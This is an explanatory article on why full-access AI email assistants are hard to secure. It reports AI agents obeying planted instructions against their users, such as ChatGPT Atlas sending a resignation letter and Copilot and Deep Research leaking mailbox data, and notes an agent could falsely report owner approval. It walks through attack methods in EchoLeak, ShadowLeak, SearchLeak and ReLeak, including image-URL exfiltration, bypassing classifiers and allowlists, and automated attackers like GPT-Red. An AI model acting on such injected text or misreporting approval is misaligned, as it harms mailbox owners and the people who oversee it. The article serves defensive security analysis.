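# Why AI email assistants with full access to a mailbox have been hard to ship safely

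## What a full-access email assistant does and why the inbox is a hard place for it

An AI email assistant uses a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, to read a person's mail. It may also draft, send, forward, file or delete mail. An assistant with full access can read the whole mailbox and act on it, including by sending messages in the owner's name. Developers were showing prototypes in early 2023. By September 2026, the general press was advising consumers about finished products. Egbon (2026) warned readers of the technology site Engadget, in *Claude can help manage your email inbox, but there are some risks*, that letting Anthropic's assistant, Claude, send mail without their approval could cause problems.

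Most of the difficulty arises because anyone can send text to an inbox, and the model processes that text the same way it processes its owner's instructions.

### One request, step by step

Suppose the owner types "summarise today's mail and answer what is urgent". The app puts this request in the model's context, the single stretch of text the model works from, along with the developer's standing instructions and a list of tools. A tool is an operation that ordinary software can perform, such as searching the mailbox or sending a message. The model uses a tool by writing a tool call, which is a line in an agreed format.

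In *Prompt injection*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) described an early example, a phone prototype by Justin Alvey. Alvey's instructions to the model included sample commands, such as one for fetching unread, important mail from the last two days. When the model wrote such a command, the surrounding software ran it and returned the result as text, which the model turned into a spoken answer. In the demonstration, the assistant reported that someone named Amy was asking whether Alvey was ready to submit. Alvey dictated half a sentence, and the assistant sent Amy a reply.

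Newer assistants run on the same loop. For the request above, the first tool call fetches the day's messages. The software uses a permission the owner granted earlier to copy the text of the messages from the mail service into the context, beside the owner's request. The model then writes the summary. For each message it classes as urgent, it writes another tool call with a recipient, subject and body, and the software sends the email. The mail service receives a valid request from an authorised app, but nothing in the request shows who came up with the wording.

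The model can act on the mailbox only through tool calls, which ordinary software can still refuse. The request also leaves open which messages are urgent, who gets an answer and what the answer discloses, all of which depend on what the senders wrote. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example, in which the owner asks the assistant to answer an email "with the information the sender is requesting". The owner wants the assistant to act on someone else's words, so a blanket rule to ignore whatever emails ask for would stop the product from working.

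### The ladder of permissions

The damage a bad tool call can do depends on what access the mailbox owner has granted. In Gmail, an app requests named permissions, called OAuth scopes, and the owner approves them.

The lowest level of access is read-only. Google offers a scope that lets an app only view messages and settings. A read-only assistant can still mislead its owner by giving a false summary or leaving out an important message. It can also leak data if the app around the model provides another way to send it out, as happened with EchoLeak, a flaw in a read-only Microsoft assistant.

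An assistant can stop at drafting and leave sending to the owner, who may send the text after a quick glance. However, no Gmail scope covers drafting alone, since the one for managing drafts also allows sending. Developers of a draft-only Gmail assistant therefore have to prevent sending in their own code. Microsoft's *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared* permission lets an app create, read, update and delete mail but not send it.

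One way to do that is to withhold the sending tools altogether. *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026), by the small developer Considus, describes an MCP server for Proton mail, which offers an AI agent a fixed list of tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. The server has three settings: read-only, organise and full. In the organise setting, the assistant can file, label and draft, but the five tools that send mail are missing from its list. The developer reasons that a persuasive email could get the assistant to abandon a refusal, because the refusal is only part of the conversation, but couldn't get it to use a tool it doesn't have.

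An assistant that can send email can leak private information to outsiders and write as its owner. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that limiting it to recipients inside the owner's organisation stops data from leaving, but doesn't prevent the assistant from sending a coworker a message, apparently from the owner, asking for approval of a security-sensitive action.

If an assistant can delete mail, an attacker or a simple mistake can remove something the owner needed to see. Google offers two levels of access here. One scope lets an app read, compose and send mail, but not permanently delete it by bypassing the trash. The broadest scope also allows permanent deletion, and Google tells developers to request it only if their app needs it. Few assistants would, because they can tidy an inbox just as well by moving mail to the trash.

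### What is special about mail

Many AI tools read untrusted content, meaning anything that someone other than the user could have written. An attacker who plants text on a web page has to wait for an assistant to visit, but one who knows a user's email address can send text directly to the user's email assistant, as often as they like and at almost no cost.

Access to a mailbox is unusually valuable. In *Agentic Email*, the software author Martin Fowler (2026) calls email "the nerve center of my life" and worries that whoever controls a mailbox can take over other accounts too, because many services let users reset forgotten passwords by email. Public advice on account security has long made the same point. *Use a strong and separate password for your email*, from the NI Cyber Security Centre in Northern Ireland, warns that a criminal inside a mailbox could read private information, including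 banking details, send messages as the owner and reset the owner's other passwords. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives nearly the same list.

Both agencies were concerned with stolen passwords. A full-access assistant has all of these powers legitimately, so a stranger who can steer it can use them without a password.

### Prompt injection and the missing boundary

Attackers can steer an assistant through prompt injection, which is text that a model is given as material but follows as an instruction. In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which a sentence inside a passage for translation made OpenAI's GPT-3 do something other than translate. A day later, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) named the flaw. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) then showed that an attacker can also plant instructions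 in material that the model later retrieves, a variant it called indirect prompt injection. The paper demonstrated the attack against Microsoft's Bing chat and its own test applications, and listed assistants that read email, look up personal data and send messages among the likely targets. It also warned that an injected message could spread from one such assistant to the next like a computer worm.

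Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, a flaw in websites that use SQL, the language of database commands. A vulnerable site inserts a visitor's text directly into a command, so a visitor can type SQL and have the database run it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. This guarantees that the database never runs the text as a command, whatever the attacker writes. In 2022 Willison hoped that language models might get similar protection from separate channels for instructions and data. Four days after naming the problem, he admitted in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022) that he had "no idea how to reliably beat" it. In April 2023 he added a note to his first post saying that separate channels looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

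*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 NCSC article by David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, explains why comparing the two attacks is misleading. A database handles commands and stored values differently, so engineers can enforce the difference. A language model receives one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next one. The owner's request and the stranger's email are both just earlier parts of that sequence. Developers can label the email as data, train the model to give the owner's instructions priority, or add a separate classifier that looks for injected instructions. David C regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction that the technology itself lacks. They make attacks harder, but he thinks they may never stop prompt injection the way parameterised queries stop SQL injection.

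He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its access. Engineers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should plan for an attacker who can directly use every tool the model can call, and should enforce limits in ordinary software. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a mistake to build it on a language model.

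David C passes on a rule, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This rule is awkward for email because all a stranger can do to someone else's mailbox is put a message in it. An assistant that followed the rule strictly could read and summarise the day's mail, but it could not send anything afterwards, so it would fail if asked to "answer what is urgent". Some designs try to restore a boundary outside the model without giving up so much. The best known is CaMeL, which offers a guarantee but makes the assistant less useful.

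A serious counterargument is that models have become much better at resisting prompt injection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most of the attacks the company knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a running log on Willison's weblog, relays a stronger result from August 2026. Trajectory Labs, a firm commissioned by Anthropic, tried 72 injection scenarios on coding agents, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models running with an automatic check on their actions.

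That is a large change from 2023, when Willison could break GPT-4's instructions after a little experimenting. But the rate was measured on a fixed set of scenarios for coding tools, not mailboxes. Zero successes in 720 independent tries would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 per cent (the 95 per cent bound), and an adaptive attacker, who studies the defences and adjusts, does not stick to the test set. Small rates also matter for email, because an attack that works once in a thousand times will succeed about a hundred times if it is sent to 100,000 assistants. OpenAI finds that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, in which a con artist makes a plausible request, and that filtering them out is much the same problem as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. A developer can reasonably expect most injected emails to fail, but cannot promise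 an owner that all of them will.

### The lethal trifecta

Because the model may sometimes follow a stranger's instructions, the risk depends on what else the system can do at the time. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. If a system has all three, an attacker can send it a message that gets it to leak private data. Willison calls this leak exfiltration, and says it can happen through any route by which the software contacts an outside server, even loading an image.

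An email assistant has all three parts of the trifecta almost by definition. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a design rule for developers, uses the example of an imaginary Email-Bot that reads new messages from various senders, consults the existing inbox for context and sends replies. Each of these abilities is a reason to want the product, and each supplies one of the three parts. Meta also widens the third part to cover any change of state, which includes deleting mail, even though nothing leaves the mailbox. Under its rule, an agent should have at most two of the three within a session unless a human or some other reliable check supervises it.

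For Email-Bot, Meta offers three ways to comply. The bot can read mail only from trusted senders, but then it can't help with the rest of the inbox. It can work without sensitive data, which in practice means using a test account. Or it can send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. The third option preserves most of what an email assistant does, and Willison likewise thinks the ability to send data out is generally the easiest part to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, restricts that ability by limiting outbound network requests. The company's security chief described it as a trade-off for people at elevated risk and said it wasn't meant for everyone.

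Fowler describes a stricter version that someone he spoke to had built for email. The agent has read-only access and no connection to the internet. It writes its proposed replies and other actions into a plain text file, so that formatting cannot hide anything from the reviewer. For the request above, the owner still gets the summary, but has to read each urgent reply in the file and send it by hand. No replies go out while the owner is asleep or in a meeting, which is when an urgent message most needs an answer. Fowler accepts that the scheme is "far less capable than full agentic email" and suspects that safety may require this loss of capability. Some risk remains, because an email with injected instructions can still distort the summary or a draft, and an owner who trusts the draft will send it.

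### What "safely" has to cover

An assistant can also do harm when no email in the inbox is malicious. It may misjudge what is urgent, answer the wrong person, or take "clear out the old newsletters" more broadly than the owner meant. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an assistant with unrestricted access to a computer's files might accidentally delete many of them. Meta states explicitly that its rule does not cover agents' mistakes. An assistant that reads mail only from close friends satisfies the rule and can still delete all of it. How well an assistant resists attackers is weak evidence of how well it does what its owner meant, and vice versa.

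A third demand is to keep the harm small and reversible when either of the first two fails. The obvious tool is confirmation, which requires the owner to approve an action before it happens. Willison recommended it for email in 2023, with the user reviewing each message before it is sent. This is easy on a desktop screen, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect it to be much more of a burden by voice, and they warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. The August 2026 figures that Willison relays support that warning. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent and swapped one permission request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it, while the company's automatic check would have blocked 89 per cent. A draft email is easier to judge than a line of code, so people may do better with mail, but their refusal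 rate would have to rise a lot before confirmation was a reliable safeguard.

Confirmation is also less reliable when the assistant itself records the owner's approval, as it does in the Considus server. An assistant under an attacker's influence could falsely report that the owner had agreed, and the developer calls the step "a speed bump and not a wall". A second rule does not rely on the model. The server refuses to send to any address that has appeared only in the body of a message or in an attachment, unless the owner has approved that address in a settings file the assistant cannot reach.

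Some of the assistant's actions are easier to undo than others. The owner can fix a wrong label in a second and recover a deleted message from the trash, provided the app didn't request permission to delete messages permanently. But nobody can reliably recall a sent message. If the owner asks the assistant to "summarise today's mail and answer what is urgent", a poor reply is therefore much more serious than a poor summary, which the owner can check against the inbox.

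## EchoLeak: a Microsoft assistant that could only read, and still leaked

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook, PowerPoint and Teams. It answers an employee's questions by drawing on their mailbox, files and chats. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research arm of the start-up Aim Security, found that an outsider could make Copilot leak this material by sending the employee a single email. The attack was zero-click, meaning it worked without the employee opening the email or clicking anything. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak.

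Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak*, a case study published by the AI association AAAI, that Copilot could read mail but could not send it on its own. For email, it had the lowest level of permission. Data could still get out because the software that displayed Copilot's answers could contact other servers.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January, but Microsoft did not fully fix it until May. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Aim's chief technology officer, Adir Gruss, told *Fortune* that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and then discovered further problems in May. He thought the delay was on the "(very) high side", and said it happened partly because the flaw was new and the right teams at Microsoft had to get involved and learn how it worked. Microsoft made the final fix on its own servers, so customers had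 nothing to install.

The two companies disclosed the flaw on 11 June 2025 under the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10 (*CVE-2025-32711*, 2025). Neither company knows of any attacker who used it, and Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected. Outsiders can't easily check this, because a victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image.

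### From an ordinary question to a leak

The attack began when the employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question. To answer, Copilot searches the employee's mail and documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's context, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. If the search picked out the attacker's email, its text entered the context alongside the company's internal documents.

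SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* and Aim's own technical report both describe the user's question as the trigger. "Zero-click" therefore means that the victim did nothing unusual, though they still had to use Copilot. Gruss's account in *Fortune* differs in that Copilot scans mail in the background, which would make the question unnecessary.

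The model followed the injected instructions and wrote an answer containing a web address, in which it had included private data from its context. When an answer includes an image, the browser automatically requests the image from its address. This request sends the full address to the server, so whoever runs the server can read the data.

No step in this sequence required a tool call to send anything. The model only wrote text, and the display software acted on it, so a developer who checked every tool call for data leaks would have found nothing to block. To know whether an assistant can send data out, a developer also has to examine what happens to its answers after the model writes them.

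Aim's technical report, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), describes an attack that could expose whatever was in the model's context: the chat so far, the documents and messages fetched for the question, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. The attacker could not browse the rest of the mailbox at will. An employee who asked about a planned acquisition might therefore have exposed far more sensitive material, such as the plan itself, than one who asked about the canteen.

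### The protections in the way

Microsoft had three defenses against this kind of attack. A separate classifier was meant to catch injected instructions before they reached the model, other software removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers, and the browser loaded images only from a list of approved sites. Aim's researchers got past all three, and in the final version the data left through a Microsoft service on the approved list. They also kept Copilot from citing the malicious email as a source, which made the leak harder to trace. As far as Ravia knew, no setting available to a company's administrators would have prevented the attack.

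Three layers of defence protect less against an adaptive attacker, who can work on one layer at a time, than against random attempts. If each layer independently stopped 90 per cent of random attempts, only one in a thousand would get through. Aim's team first had an attack that needed the victim to click a link, then one that needed the victim to accept an invitation, and finally one that needed neither. An attacker can reuse a working chain like this against other customers until the vendor notices.

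The detector was the only one of the three that looked for the injection itself. Ravia considers detection inherently difficult but possible, because injections vary in topic, wording, tone and language, and developers have few good collections of real injections to train on. The LLMail-Inject contest has since provided figures on how well Microsoft's detector works.

Aim coined the term "LLM scope violation" for cases in which text from an untrusted source makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. Willison (2025), in a blog entry on Aim's report, doubted that the pattern was new or needed a name, since he had already seen such leaks in a dozen products. Aim's claim to a "first" was narrower. It knew of no earlier zero-click flaw in a major AI product that worked without specific user behaviour and without tight limits on what could leak. Willison traced the leaks to the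 missing boundary between instructions and data, and Gruss gave Goldman much the same diagnosis. If they are right, a vendor can fix every flaw used in one attack and still be exposed to another.

### What might have stopped it

Reddy and Gujral propose changes at both ends of the chain. They worked from public information and ran no experiments, so their assessment of each remedy is informed reasoning.

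They would sort Copilot's input by where it came from. Copilot would answer questions about internal matters from internal sources, and would use mail from outsiders only when the user asked for it. They argue that EchoLeak "fails by design" under this rule. The rule suits a question about company policy, but an email assistant would struggle with it. A request to "summarise today's mail and answer what is urgent" is mostly about messages from outside, and a good reply to a customer may need a figure from an internal file. The assistant would have to put both in the same context or leave the reply unfinished.

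On the output side, they would treat each answer as untrusted until ordinary software had checked it. The software could remove unapproved addresses, restrict images to a much shorter list of sites, or fetch permitted images through an intermediary that accepts only addresses the vendor has signed. It could also ask the user before contacting an outside server.

The paper includes a grid showing which remedies should stop which steps. It rates tighter site restrictions, the image intermediary and human approval as effective against the final leak. It rates sorting by source as ineffective there, which seems to conflict with the claim that EchoLeak would fail by design. The ratings may apply only once the malicious text has reached the model, in which case there is no conflict. Monitoring outgoing traffic for private data is also rated ineffective. All the measures rated effective against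 the final leak work outside the model.

### Shortwave and Superhuman

Two smaller email products had the same weakness in the model but handled its answers differently, and this affected how easily data could leave.

Shortwave is an AI email client for Gmail accounts. In July 2025, two researchers at the security firm ERNW told its developer that the assistant followed instructions in incoming mail. *Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Heinzelmann and Port, describes how they got it to vouch for a phishing email and to save a note in its long-term memory that influenced every later conversation. The attack could work even while the user was reading a different email, because Shortwave's ready-made button for finding urgent emails passed many messages to the model at once, and the malicious one only had to be among them.

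Getting private mail out of Shortwave was harder because the app did not display images in the assistant's answers. Heinzelmann and Port concluded that this effectively prevented the kind of image leak that EchoLeak used. An attacker needed either the user to click a link in the answer or the assistant to use its tool for reading web pages. That tool was off by default and required confirmation, although users could turn confirmation off. The researchers thought it very likely that people would turn the tool on and the confirmation off, but they had no usage figures.

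Shortwave confirmed the report within a day and had added new safeguards by mid-August. It now shows users exactly what the assistant has saved to memory and displays the full address before opening a link. It also added a warning about hidden commands to the model's standing instructions and restricted the web tool to paying customers. ERNW did not retest the tool, and Shortwave was still considering the researchers' suggestions for it when they published their findings on 2 September.

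Superhuman, an email app owned by the same company as Grammarly, displayed images only from approved sites. One of these was a Google documents domain that also hosts a service for storing information submitted by visitors, so an attacker could collect data there without using a suspicious site. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, published by the security firm PromptArmor in January 2026, reports that asking for a summary of recent mail could trigger a leak if the inbox contained a malicious email, even an unopened one. In the firm's tests, one answer leaked the full text of several sensitive emails, and another leaked parts of more than 40. The emails included financial, legal and medical information.

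Willison (2026) identified the rule that approved the Google domain as the root cause. Changing that rule would not have been enough to stop leaks, because PromptArmor found that the assistant's web search could open any address. A related product, Superhuman Go, leaked financial data from a connected mailbox after reading a web page with injected instructions, so the attacker didn't need to send an email.

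Superhuman responded much faster than Microsoft had. PromptArmor reported the first flaws on the night of Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on Monday and released its first repair on Tuesday. It kept fixing related problems, including some reported in January, until the day before publication on 12 January. Superhuman was faster partly because a vendor can disable a feature more quickly than it can repair one. Microsoft might have found it harder to disable features in a product used by so many companies, but it left its customers exposed for months while it worked on a fix.

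### Copilot after EchoLeak

Researchers kept finding new ways to get data out of Microsoft's assistants. Varonis, a data-security company, published three in 2026. Each started with the victim clicking a link that led to a genuine Microsoft site and contained the attacker's instructions. The assistant treats these instructions as though the user had typed them. Such a link can arrive by email or any other channel.

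The first, described in Varonis' *Reprompt*, affected the consumer version of Copilot. Its safeguard against putting private data into web requests covered only the first request. After the initial click, the attacker's server could keep sending new instructions, even if the victim closed the chat. Microsoft fixed the flaw, which did not affect business customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot.

A similar attack on the business version followed in June. In Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), a click made Copilot search the victim's mail and put what it found into an image address. Copilot had a step that made images in its answers harmless, but it ran only once the answer was complete, after the browser had already requested the image. The demonstration took only the subject line of an email, but services often put login codes there, and an attacker with such a code may be able to enter another account.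 Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it.

The data in SearchLeak left through Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which was on Copilot's list of approved sites. Bing was also one of more than two dozen entries on the list that Ravia published a year earlier, and the data in EchoLeak had left through another. Varonis now advises companies to treat any approved site that fetches addresses on a visitor's behalf as a route through which data could leak.

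The third finding again concerned the consumer version. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a link that could make Copilot read a connected Gmail account and pass on what it found. In one test, the assistant retrieved an email containing a password. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft released its patches on 18 August 2026, a longer wait than for EchoLeak. Varonis had seen no evidence that criminals had used the flaw.

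Links that carry instructions are easy to make, and people click on them. Companies already use them, though for marketing rather than theft. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The prompts were meant to make assistants remember those companies as trusted sources or recommend them first.

On 3 December 2026, EchoLeak's discoverers, now part of the network-security company Cato Networks, announced three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak, one year on. As before, the user did not have to open the malicious email, and the attack began when they asked Copilot for something. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), each attack sent data out by a different route: an image address,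 a link to a saved file, or code. The code route worked despite a documented block on outbound traffic. The image route went through Bing again, according to NEXO CAUSAL's *ReLeak* (2026). Microsoft fixed one attack on 17 September and the others on 11 and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real attacks that used them.

Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes the researchers' verdict that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells protection for AI systems and benefits when customers worry about them. The same history can also be read more charitably, since browsers and operating systems need constant security fixes too, and people still use them safely enough. Microsoft repaired each of these flaws, and nobody has reported a theft that used one. Attackers without the skill or patience of a professional research team may find ordinary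 phishing emails easier.

But ordinary repairs often remove the cause of a flaw, as parameterised queries do for SQL injection. The fixes to Copilot closed particular exits for data, while the model continued to follow some instructions from strangers. New features also add exits. Two of ReLeak's three exits, the saved file and the code, played no part in EchoLeak. Shortwave's decision not to display images was more thorough because it removed one kind of exit entirely, so nobody had to judge which sites were safe.

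### Microsoft's layered defence

Microsoft (2025) set out its approach in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, published the month after EchoLeak became public. The company accepts that some injections will succeed and aims to design its products so that they cause no harm. It compares this to the way operating systems limit the damage from undiscovered programming errors. Its guidance also advises developers to assume that indirect prompt injection is inevitable. David C at the NCSC takes a similar position.

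The defence has three layers. The first tries to prevent injections from working. Microsoft writes standing instructions that discourage the model from obeying outside text, and uses a technique called Spotlighting, which marks or transforms that text so the model can tell it apart from the user's request. The second layer detects injections with a classifier called Prompt Shields, which Microsoft updates as new attacks appear. The third limits what an injection can do if it gets past the other two.

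Microsoft also distinguishes between probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail whatever the model does. The first two layers are probabilistic. The company says detecting injections deterministically is still an open research problem, so any guarantee has to come from the third layer.

That layer includes three main measures, and EchoLeak and its successors tested some more than others. One is to limit what Copilot can read. Companies can label sensitive files and prevent Copilot from summarising them, which reduces how much data can leak, however an attacker gets it out. However, a separate bug later let Copilot summarise confidential mail. Limiting access is also less useful for an email assistant, whose main job is to read the mailbox.

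Another measure is to require the user's approval. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it. This strongly protects against an assistant sending something its owner didn't want sent. It could not have stopped EchoLeak, because the data left when the answer appeared on screen, before the employee had anything to approve.

Microsoft's remaining measure is to block known ways of getting data out, such as an image-based leak reported by the researcher Johann Rehberger. The company says that it blocked this technique deterministically, and that it fixes every reported flaw and looks for variants of it. But more than ten months after Microsoft wrote this, both SearchLeak and one of the ReLeak attacks used images again. Each block may well have worked against the method it was built for, but the guarantee did not extend to methods that Microsoft had yet to discover.

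Microsoft is also researching more fundamental changes. One project, FIDES, uses information-flow control, an established security technique that tracks where data comes from and restricts where it can go. In the meantime, the company could shorten Copilot's list of approved sites, or stop displaying images in answers that draw on outside mail, and users would lose fairly little. The developer of a full-access email assistant has a harder problem, because the owner wants the assistant to be able to send messages to outsiders, and those messages can also leak data.

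## ChatGPT connected to Gmail: two demonstrated attacks and OpenAI's response

ChatGPT users can connect a Gmail account so that the assistant can use their mail when it answers. In 2025, the network-security company Radware used a single email to make ChatGPT send private data from a connected mailbox to an outside server. OpenAI later published its own attack on ChatGPT, in which a planted email made the assistant submit its user's resignation.

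### ShadowLeak

Radware attacked Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that spends five to 30 minutes reading sources and then writes a report. Users can ask it to cover their mail as well as the web. Radware's *ShadowLeak* gives the example of a user who asks for a report on the day's emails about a new employee. The inbox holds a genuine message with the employee's name and address, and another from the attacker. Deep Research reads both, follows the attacker's instructions and opens a web address that contains the employee's details. The attacker receives the details because he or she runs the server at that address.

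As with EchoLeak, the user never had to open the malicious email, and the agent didn't need permission to send mail.

OpenAI's safeguards stopped the first versions of the attack. The model flagged a plain request for private data as malicious, and even when the researchers got it to treat the task as legitimate, they struggled to make it open a suspicious address. They used the parts of its reasoning that ChatGPT displayed to revise the email until the attack worked every time in repeated tests. A criminal could have refined the email the same way on a private account and sent the victim only the final version.

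Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, a service that passes such reports to companies. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, then acknowledged the flaw and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware published its findings on 18 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*. The fix took about seven weeks, compared with roughly four months for EchoLeak.

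### Why the user's company could not see the leak

Companies look for data theft on equipment they control, such as their office network and their employees' laptops. In EchoLeak, the employee's browser sent the data out by requesting an image, so the company's monitoring software might have detected it. Deep Research fetched the mail from Google and sent the stolen details to the attacker from OpenAI's servers. The data never crossed the company's network, so its security software had nothing to inspect. Google would have seen an authorised app reading mail, as the user had asked. The user saw nothing unusual, because the leak didn't require anything to appear on screen.

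ChatGPT restricted the images in its answers to known sites. But Radware observed no comparable limit on the addresses Deep Research could open, so an attacker could choose any destination.

Radware suggests that companies remove hidden content from emails before an agent reads them, but it has more faith in software that continuously compares the agent's actions with what the user asked for. Radware sells protection for AI agents, so it has an interest in this advice. With Deep Research, though, only OpenAI could check each action as it happened. A company that uses an email assistant that runs on someone else's servers has to rely on the provider to notice and report a leak.

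### The resignation letter

The second attack involved ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with ChatGPT built in, launched in October 2025. In its agent mode, ChatGPT looks at web pages and clicks and types as the user would. If the user has logged in to a mail site, the agent can do almost anything there that the user can, including sending messages. Gmail's OAuth scopes don't limit it because it works through the user's session, not as a separate app with its own permissions.

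OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the demonstration. An attacker sends the user an email containing instructions to write a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While doing this, the agent finds the attacker's email, treats its instructions as authoritative, and sends the resignation letter instead of writing the out-of-office reply.

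The attacker in this case receives no data, so a defence against exfiltration would not have helped. A rule that restricts outgoing mail to people inside the organisation would not have helped either, since the chief executive is one of them. OpenAI says it designs its agents to ask for confirmation before they send an email, but it doesn't mention a confirmation in its account of the demonstration. The agent may have skipped the step, the user may have approved the letter, or the test may have run without a confirmation step.

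### Training a model to attack

OpenAI found this attack with a language model it had trained to write injections through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever succeeded. The attacking model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model uses this record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before producing a final version.

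OpenAI expects its own attacker to have an advantage over criminals because it doesn't show outsiders the agent's full reasoning. The attacker learned to steer the agent through harmful tasks with tens or even hundreds of steps. It also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports.

OpenAI then retrains the agent on the attacks that defeat it, teaching it to ignore them and follow the user's request. Successful attacks can also expose weaknesses in the monitoring, the standing instructions or the surrounding software, which OpenAI fixes separately. By the time it published the demonstration on 22 December, every Atlas user had a retrained model. But the company gave no success rates before or after the retraining, so outsiders couldn't tell how much it had helped.

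In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reported figures for a stronger attacker of the same kind. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a group of defending models. It rewarded GPT-Red for each successful attack, and the defenders for resisting attacks and completing their original task. If defenders had been rewarded only for resisting, they could have scored well by refusing to do anything. In a test against an older model, GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human testers. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, which became highly resistant to its attacks.

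OpenAI had used GPT-Red's predecessors to train every production model since GPT-5.3, and each release resisted attacks better than the one before. But the finished GPT-Red could still break nearly every model up to GPT-5.5. High robustness scores therefore call for caution, because they depend heavily on how good the attacker in the test was, and a better one may appear within months.

### How far the comparison with scams holds

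In its December post, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It expects attackers to keep adapting and hopes to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive. Nolan (2025) reported that outside experts regarded the risk as "a feature not a bug" (*OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

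Much of the comparison is fair, since the best injections now resemble a con artist's plausible request. Organisations cope with fraud by limiting what one employee can do alone and requiring a second person to approve large payments, and a developer can restrict an AI agent in similar ways. It would be odd to demand that an email assistant be impossible to fool when nobody expects that of a company's employees.

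But the Atlas agent made a stranger mistake than most fraud victims do, because it treated text from the inbox as though it had the user's authority. A human assistant who was writing an out-of-office reply and found an email with orders to resign on the boss's behalf would know that the orders came from someone else. To fool that assistant, a con artist would have to pose as the boss or invent a very good story.

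Attackers can also rehearse on a model in a way they can't on a person. OpenAI tested this on an AI agent from Andon Labs that was running a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy of the agent, then attacked the real one. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer that for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. Radware's repeated attempts on Deep Research were a slower, manual version of this. Because many people share one model, an attack that works on one account may also work on others.

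Having one model for everyone also helps the defence, because OpenAI can retrain it once to protect all Atlas users against a newly discovered attack. Staff who take a course on fraud will forget some of it and apply the rest unevenly. Developers can also remove abilities from software completely, as Considus does by withholding the sending tools, which no employer can do with a member of staff. OpenAI is probably right that some injections will always fool the model, but the comparison with scams makes the consequences look harder to prevent than they are.

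### Safeguards around the model

OpenAI's agents are supposed to ask for confirmation before consequential actions such as completing a purchase or sending an email. OpenAI tells users to check the action and the information it would share, but people often approve such requests without much thought. Fortune (2025) reported at the launch of the Atlas browser that it also has a "Watch Mode", meant to keep the user aware and in control while the agent works on sensitive sites. A user who has to supervise the agent in their mailbox saves less time by using it. Atlas can also run logged out of the user's accounts, but then it can't read their mail.

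OpenAI also advises users to give specific, limited tasks and to avoid requests like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", since a broad request makes it easier for an injection to influence the agent. This is sensible, but OpenAI acknowledges that it does not remove the risk. The user in its own demonstration had made a narrow request, asking only for an out-of-office reply. Many people also want an email assistant for broad jobs such as "Summarise today's mail and answer what is urgent", which is close to the example OpenAI warns against.

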